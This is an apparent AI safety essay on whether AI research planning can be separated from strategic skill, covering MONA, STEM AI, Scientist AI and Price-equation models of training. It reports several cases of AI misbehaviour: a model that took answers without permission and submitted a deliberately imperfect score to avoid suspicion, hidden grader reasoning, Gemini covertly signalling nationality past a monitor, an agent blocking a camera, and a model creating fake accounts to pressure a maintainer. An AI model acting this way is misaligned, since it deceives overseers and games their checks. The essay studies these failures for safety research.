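A model can try to please a grader without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could pass its tests by writing the expected answers into its code but doesn't, because it thinks a grader would notice. The model behaves as its developers intend, but only after reasoning about how someone else will react.

A fixed grader is not much of an opponent, though, because it doesn't react to the model. A person can, and Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a model considered how a person would react to its score on a technical task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

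### How judged research could teach a model of the judge

When a judge scores experiments proposed by an AI, a proposal can score well because the experiment is good or because it suits the judge's taste. If the judge likes confident writing, for example, proposals from an AI that has noticed this will do slightly better than equally good ones from an AI that hasn't.

Evolutionary biologists have an equation for how quickly selection makes a trait more common. It is called the Price equation, and researchers have begun to apply it to reinforcement learning:

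$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* measures the trait in each attempt, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and bars mark averages. The first term measures selection, which spreads a trait if attempts that have it tend to earn more reward. The second term measures how the trait changes as it passes from one round to the next.

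As an invented example, suppose that 10% of an AI's proposals consider what the judge wants. These proposals score 0.6 on average, and the others score 0.5. If each round of training reproduces proposals in proportion to their scores, the share that consider the judge rises to 11.8% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. Real training doesn't copy proposals like this, but a small advantage can build up in a similar way.

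Training can strengthen a trait that doesn't cause higher scores. In biology, a useless gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features inside a model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial association with reward helped predict whether selection made it stronger or weaker, though the size of the change varied between features. Thinking about the judge might spread in the same way if the AI happened to do it more often in its better proposals.

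Variety in training may strengthen the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes traits more common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

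Extending the invented example shows why. Suppose a trick multiplies scores by 1.2 in just one environment, while thinking about the judge multiplies them by 1.1 everywhere. After twenty rounds in that one environment, the odds of using the trick have grown 38-fold and the odds of thinking about the judge about 7-fold. If the developer spreads the twenty rounds evenly across ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick works in only two rounds, so its odds grow only 1.4-fold. The odds of thinking about the judge still grow about 7-fold, because it raises scores in all twenty rounds.

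*Physics of RL*, which describes a toy model of the same process, adds that enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if the model hardly ever reasons that way at first. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about real training.

Varied practice would also encourage good general habits, such as checking one's work. The developer therefore faces a difficult choice, because a good research planner needs varied practice, but that variety also makes it useful for the model to think about the judge.

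If this account is right, research and strategy could improve together even if they relied on separate mechanisms inside the model, because training would reward both. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same research tasks, scoring one by a judge's opinion and the other by measured results, and then compare their skill at strategy. If only the first copy became a better strategist, the cause would be the judge's scoring rather than the research.

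Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for considering their research tasks comparatively safe to automate. They say that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determined whether a method worked. But automatic scoring may not remove the problem entirely. The fake documents in the o3 experiments described an automatic code grader, and later versions of the model still sided with it. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. A model that has learned to reason about what its grader rewards might also reason this way about its supervisors.

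### Damaging the parameters behind theory of mind

Experimenters can damage a network much more precisely than a stroke damages a brain. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that matter most for theory of mind. They estimated how much a small change in each parameter would increase a model's errors on stories about what people believe. From the parameters that mattered most, they excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each remaining one with an average value.

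Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, lowered scores considerably. The average score on the stories fell from 62% to 49% for Llama 3-8B and from 67% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

The damage harmed other abilities too, which weakens the case that a small part of the network handles theory of mind. The damaged models became worse at repeating a passage of text, especially a long one. Most also did worse on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with some of the largest losses in subjects such as business ethics.

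In the control stories, the character knows the truth, for example because someone has said what is in the bag, so the model doesn't have to separate a false belief from the facts. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 49% to 19% on the false-belief stories, but also from 73% to 52% on the controls. In one version of Llama 3-8B, the score on one kind of false-belief story rose from 87.5% to 96%, while the model's overall average fell.

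Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models track word order. Most of them represent a word's position by rotating some of the numbers that stand for the word, and the damage disrupted the strongest of these position signals. It also disturbed attention, which determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Part of one network that had concentrated on words such as "the" and "of" shifted towards commas. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this kind of rotation, did slightly better on the stories after the same damage.

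A model that loses track of word order will struggle with a story about who saw what, much as patients with frontal damage can fail belief tests because they can't follow the story. The parameters that Wu and colleagues found therefore seem to support many abilities, not just reasoning about beliefs. Damaging them would probably harm research planning too, since a planner has to read, but that would be poor evidence that research planning and strategy depend on a single faculty.

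The size of the effect is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues tried many levels of damage for each model and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most, which probably exaggerates the loss. Even at that level, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's theory of mind hardly changed. They didn't test research planning, so the experiment doesn't show whether damage could remove theory of mind and leave research planning intact.

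Another intervention, which Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, is more relevant to strategy. Anthropic found that during training the model more often reasoned about graders without showing this in its written output. When researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Some of its success in training therefore seems to have depended on representing the grader. But it may have lost only the reward it had been getting by cheating, in which case it could still be as good at the tasks themselves. Scoring its work with tests it could not exploit would help show whether its ability had also declined.

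### Strategy without research

Some programs have been excellent at strategic search with no research skill. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time. But it couldn't choose an experiment, because it represented only the positions and moves of a board game.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, also had to deal with people, and it played Diplomacy at a human level. It combined, according to Liu and colleagues, a language model with a separate algorithm for strategic planning, and neither part did research.

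These programs can search strategically without research skill, but that doesn't show that an AI could be good at research without strategy. Good research may require everything that strategy does, plus other skills, such as judging which questions are worth asking.

AlphaZero also had an unusually simple task. It needed only the rules of a board game and its own play, so it learned nothing about people. An AI that plans research also has to learn about the world, and current models do this mostly by reading what people have written.

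## Choosing a design that keeps research planning and leaves strategy out

Current models pick up strategic skill from text about people, and training can add more when it rewards them for anticipating how a judge will respond. A developer who wants a research planner without that skill therefore has to deliberately withhold something. Researchers have proposed withholding knowledge of minds, long-range planning or goals. Another option is to have someone else model adversaries.

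| What the AI lacks | Research it could still do | How the design fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of minds | Mathematics, engineering, experiments that a program can score | Technical material teaches it about people anyway | It predicts people better than its training should allow |
| A long planning horizon | Plans whose point an overseer can see | Notes carry aims past the limit, or one persuasive proposal wins approval | Its reward rises while an independent score falls |
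| Goals | Most research, in the form of answers to questions | Someone asks it for plans and carries them out | Its answers depend on whether anyone will read them |
| The job of modelling the adversary | Calibrating tests and choosing among them | The subject adapts, so the measurements go out of date | Known deceivers start to pass |

Only an AI that knows little about minds would be bad at strategy whatever its goals. Giving an AI a short planning horizon mostly removes the reward for long schemes, and an AI without goals could still know exactly how a deceiver thinks.

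### Withholding knowledge of minds

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, called for more work on AI that doesn't model people. They worried about systems that learn what people want or approve of, for example by predicting whether someone would approve a proposal. They argued that a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that uses those models to manipulate people, and that a bug could make that change.

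Human models also make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and reviewers approve it. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the AI knows nothing about reviewers, but weaker evidence if the AI has learned what they look for, because it may have found a design that only looks good. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI knows what reviewers overlook and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 60%.

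Keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't fully remove this problem. If developers fix every flaw they notice, the flaws that remain may be the ones they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout its training.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such design, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else.

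Yudkowsky's less strict version is the "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, this one could model minds only in ways on an approved list. The list might include a very simple deceiver, such as one that always watches for the most informative test. But the system would need to reliably notice when it was modelling a person, even while modelling something that people only partly affect. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, though they would struggle if the AI proposed one every second.

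Hubinger concludes that STEM AI can't do alignment work at all. Its safety comes from never thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align an AI with them. It could make matters worse by speeding up technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

This claim seems too strong for some individual tasks. A STEM AI could prove a theorem about a training method, or choose settings for an experiment whose results are all numbers. But much alignment research now studies language models, and somebody has to read what those models write. An AI that doesn't understand lying can't tell whether a new training method has reduced it, unless someone else scores the outputs.

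Avoiding models of people may also hurt performance on other tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling people could be the best way to do many tasks, partly because developers may want to copy some human ways of thinking that are hard to separate from human preferences. A commenter on the Arbital page would be shocked if developers gave up so much ability for safety. The commenter also doubted that doing so would help much, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it. That is a good reason not to rely only on keeping the AI ignorant of people, but this could still be one of several safeguards.

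Developers would also lose some oversight. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that when people supervise how an AI thinks, the AI is likely to learn about them in order to satisfy them. A developer who wants the AI to stay ignorant of people would have to give up much of this supervision.

Even technical material contains information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a transit system is for human passengers, and that abstract puzzles reflect whoever designed them. A physics textbook contains hints about what its author expected students to find difficult. Training in computer-generated virtual worlds would probably give an AI less of this information than training on human text and video, but the AI would have to rediscover a lot of science.

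Developers could look for leaks by showing the AI problems written by two people and asking which of them wrote a new problem. If it did better than chance, it would have learned something about the writers. The matched game with two tests for deception would be a more direct check. Developers should also give a copy of the AI a little text about people and see how fast it improves at strategy, because an AI that could become a good strategist by reading one book isn't very safe.

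Hubinger describes another failure that none of these checks would catch, in which a STEM AI builds a second model that does think about people. To find that model, developers would have to inspect whatever the AI makes.

### Shortening the planning horizon

Ngo's forgetful AI scientist, which loses track of its purpose after about a week, is one design with a short horizon. Yudkowsky considered it an obvious precaution to limit how much of the past a system can attend to, and to raise the limit only as far as the problem requires. But he didn't think this would make the system safe. A system may handle much longer contexts than it was trained on, as Transformer-XL did. Even a fixed limit fails if what the system can still see includes information from earlier events.

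Research agents routinely carry information forward in notes. An agent that remembers nothing from the previous day can read its log, and a log that helps it resume an experiment could also help it resume a scheme. Developers could ban notes, but then the agent couldn't run a long series of experiments either.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave the agent's memory alone and limit how far ahead its training looks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it:

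$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In MONA, only two quantities matter:

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

The agent learns from the immediate reward and from an overseer's approval. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

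For example, an agent rewarded only for immediate information would never calibrate test A before using it on a suspect model. With MONA, the agent learns to calibrate first if the overseer understands the value of calibration and approves it, and otherwise learns the worse plan. The overseer only has to recognize a good plan, which is usually easier than thinking of one. Still, an agent trained with MONA would probably not discover anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake.

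Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. It earned more reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on a set of good tests it had never seen.

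In another experiment, Gemini had to judge invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

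With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. One Welsh applicant had almost no income left after expenses, and the model's rewrite described this favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model warned that the applicant had very little to spare. The monitor almost never objected to either kind of wording. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

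The model may not have been learning to outwit its monitor, though it looks that way. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid nationality. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention it before this training. The model had found a way to pass information to its own next step, probably without needing to think about the monitor.

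The third experiment was a simple computer game in which an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in only one. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera at a range of horizons.

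Approval has to come from judging the plan, not its results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model decide each loan from the rewritten application and used the outcome of that decision as the approval, Gemini went back to hiding nationality in its tone. This requirement is hard to meet in research, where the natural way to judge a plan is to see how it turned out.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still gains by making the overseer believe an action will turn out well. A research proposal can be a single step, so an agent could still earn approval by writing to suit the overseer's tastes. Making the steps smaller helps if it lets the overseer judge each one accurately. An overseer may be able to judge one proposed experiment in an hour, but not a finished programme of fifty experiments.

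MONA also does not remove skills that a model learned in pretraining. It only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding long schemes. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Eighteen months later, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

A developer could check whether the method was failing by keeping an independent score that training never uses, as in the programming experiment. The developer could also change a detail that shouldn't matter, for example by telling a research agent that a different person will review its proposal. If the agent then proposes a different experiment, and not just different wording, it is probably planning for the reviewer.

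### Removing goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a design that explains and predicts but doesn't act. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence but no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions.

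Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then use the theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would start fresh with each question, so it would have no memory in which to keep a plan.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict them, so that it can also check the actions of other AIs. A researcher could ask it how likely a deceptive model would be to recognize a particular test. It could therefore model adversaries, and although it would have no aims of its own, someone who supplied them could use it as a strategist.

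It would choose experiments by expected information gain. A network called the generator proposes an experiment *d*. The system then picks a theory θ that it considers plausible, simulates a result *y* as if that theory were true, and calculates

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, d)}{p(y \mid d)}$$

This is positive if the theory made the result more likely than it otherwise was. The average over many simulations is the expected information gain. Before any model had learned to recognize test A, a deceptive model tested positive 90% of the time, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. It tested negative the other 10% of the time, which gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, and it is the same for a benign model, so the result matches the earlier calculation.

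Running enough simulations for every possible experiment would take too long, so a second network learns to estimate the average directly. The generator then learns to propose an experiment more often when it is expected to provide more information. Researchers can therefore choose from a range of good experiments, not just the one with the highest estimate. People carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

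The system's choice of experiment depends on which theories the calculation covers. Suppose again that deceptive models recognize test A either three times in four or never, with equal probability, and that calibration would settle which. If the theories cover both the recognition rate and the suspect, the expected information is 1 bit from calibration and 0.36 bits from running A on the suspect. The system would calibrate first, which is the better plan. If the theories cover only the suspect, the expected information from calibration is zero, and the system would skip it. But if they cover everything, the system may recommend experiments that yield a lot of information nobody needs.

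Bengio and colleagues also warn that the AI could propose experiments that gain information by tampering with its source. They would rule out such experiments and have another copy of Scientist AI check each proposal for harm. Long research programmes are riskier than single experiments. If people ask for a plan, the AI might come close to maximizing a reward simply by producing plans that are likely to succeed, and this could bring back harmful intermediate aims.

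One reader objected that the proposal draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. Bengio and colleagues describe a chess program as having a goal because it prefers winning to losing. But a developer could train a model to classify chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the move it rates highest, the classifier becomes a chess player without any change to the model itself. Similarly, a model that rates experiments becomes a research agent once it is connected to an automated laboratory.

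Another reader replied that the key factor is how training selects the outputs. Training an agent on real-world outcomes favours outputs that bring those outcomes about, even if people try to prevent them, whereas training a predictor favours true answers, whatever people do with them. If people respond to a prediction in an unexpected way, training doesn't reward the predictor for changing it to get a different response.

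This answers part of the objection, since training a system only for truth might keep it from developing aims of its own. Calling its outputs predictions doesn't make it safe, though. The reply is less reassuring when the question is about what to do, because a true answer to "Which move wins?" is a winning move, and a true answer to "What would persuade this reviewer?" is a persuasive argument. Developers would be safer asking such a system how often deceptive models recognize a test than asking it how to get a result accepted.

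A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) by Bengio and 15 co-authors, sets out a mathematical safety argument. Its guarantees apply to misalignment and agency that arise within the predictor, but they don't prevent people from using it in an agentic system. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design, presents the paper as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero's guiding principle, according to an overview of its research, is that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". Even if knowledge can exist without aims, it doesn't follow that research skill can exist without strategic skill.

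According to the introduction to Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio, critics also think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are so expensive to match. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model to check other systems. They accept that this gives weaker assurance, because such a model has learned to imitate people.

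Developers could look for hidden aims by asking the AI each question twice, once normally and once on the assumption that nobody will ever see the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest the second form as a way to stop predictions from influencing events. The two answers can differ for innocent reasons, since a published election forecast may change how people vote. But it would be a serious warning sign if the melting point the AI gave for a compound depended on whether anyone would read the answer.

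This check wouldn't reveal that someone had built an agent around the predictor. Developers would have to look at whether the surrounding software carries out the AI's suggestions and feeds the results into the next question.

### Dividing the labour

Kumar and Garrabrant mention that an AI that doesn't model people could be used if someone else turned a useful task into a well-specified one that doesn't involve people. In a study of deception, for example, people or a separate tool could model the deceiver, while the research system received only measured quantities.

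Suppose researchers have the two tests from the earlier example, where deceptive models recognize test A three times in four but never recognize test B. They also have one suspect model and some other models they trained, which they already know to be honest or deceptive.

| Step | Who does it | What the research system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Define deception and train the known models | People | Two groups of models, labelled 0 and 1 |
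| Write the tests | People | The codes A and B, and the cost of each |
| Plan and run the calibration | Research system | Positive results: 30% and 10% for A, 70% and 30% for B |
| Choose a test for the suspect | Research system | Nothing new: it calculates gains of 0.05 bits for A and 0.12 for B |
| Run B on the suspect 20 times | Software | 7 positive results |
| Interpret the results | **The division breaks down here** | No measurement of how often this suspect recognizes B |
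| Design a new test if necessary | People | A new code, C |

The division works well up to the interpretation. The system needs only the four percentages from the calibration to choose between the tests. These percentages already include the effect of models recognizing tests, so the system doesn't need to be told that this can happen, or even that the study is about deception.

A deceptive model should test positive on B about 14 times in 20, and a benign one about 6 times. If the runs are independent, 7 positives in 20 runs lower the probability of deception from 50% to 0.6%. The research system would report that the suspect is almost certainly benign.

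That conclusion depends on the suspect recognizing B no more often than the known deceivers did. But the suspect may be more capable than they are, or may have learned about B from published research. If it recognizes B every time, the results can't distinguish it from a benign model. Suppose someone who has thought carefully about the suspect estimates a 50% chance that, if deceptive, it would recognize B every time. The probability that it is deceptive is then about 33% rather than 0.6%.

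The calibration can't supply that 50%, because estimating it requires modelling the adversary. If people do that modelling, the study still depends on slow human judgement, and the AI mostly does the arithmetic and chooses the runs.

A separate AI tool could supply the estimate instead. If the tool could send only a number, it couldn't argue with anyone or write a persuasive report, but it would still have a lot of influence. If it reported 2% when the right figure was 50%, the calculated probability of deception would be 2.5%, and the researchers might release the suspect. The laboratory's safety would still depend on the honesty of an AI that is good at modelling adversaries. A predictor like Scientist AI seems a good candidate, because it could model the suspect with no reason to protect it.

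The division becomes even harder to maintain if the suspect adapts to the experimenter's choices, because the best plan is then to mix the tests in the equilibrium proportions. If people worked out what each side gains in every case and had the research system calculate the proportions, the system would still be solving a game against an opponent, even if it were given only a table of numbers.

Researchers could check whether the calibration was out of date by training new deceptive models and mixing them in with the suspects. If these models tested positive much less than 70% of the time, B would no longer be reliable. Researchers could also look at the order of the results, since a run of early positives followed by negatives might mean that the suspect had begun to recognize B. Neither check would expose a suspect that recognized B from the start and was better at recognizing it than every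 known deceiver.

### The case for making AI a better strategist

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, argues for almost the opposite. Dai hopes an AI with enough strategic competence would recognize that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is too dangerous to continue. It might see that it wasn't good enough at alignment or philosophy to build better systems safely, and help people arrange a worldwide pause.

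Like Nanda, Dai mostly means judgement about the big picture. But Dai also expects the AIs to help bring about the pause by advising and persuading people, so the proposal would probably make them better at outmanoeuvring people too.

The proposal warns that a research planner without big-picture judgement might carry out a dangerous programme very well and never question it. People would have to notice the danger themselves, while the research moved much faster than they were used to.

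Dai thinks strategic competence may be easier to teach than philosophical competence. In both, feedback is scarce and people have to judge the answers. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy looks like, and developers can build on smaller strategic skills that are easier to train. Dai would also rather have AIs give advice than simply refuse to work on more powerful AI. Companies could treat a refusal as a fault and train it away, and many people who work on AI haven't refused such work themselves.

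Dai concedes that the plan could backfire if the AIs are misaligned, because better strategy would make it easier for them to take over. A developer therefore needs to be fairly confident that they are aligned first. Suppose a misaligned strategist would do ten times as much harm as an aligned one would do good. Improving the AI's strategy would then be worthwhile only if the chance that it is aligned were above about 91%. Low scores for bad behaviour in tests don't justify that much confidence well when models often recognize that they are being tested.

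Commenters on the proposal raised other problems. One wrote that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world to stop it. The same commenter worried that companies might train AIs to be biased against accurate assessments of the risk. Another commenter expected strategic competence to improve along with general ability, even if no one worked on it.

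Someone responded to a similar suggestion from Dai by proposing AI tools that help groups of people think strategically. This would fit better with a research planner that is poor at strategy, since people would still make the final judgement. But a tool that gives good strategic advice has to understand strategy, so developers would still have to decide how far to trust it.
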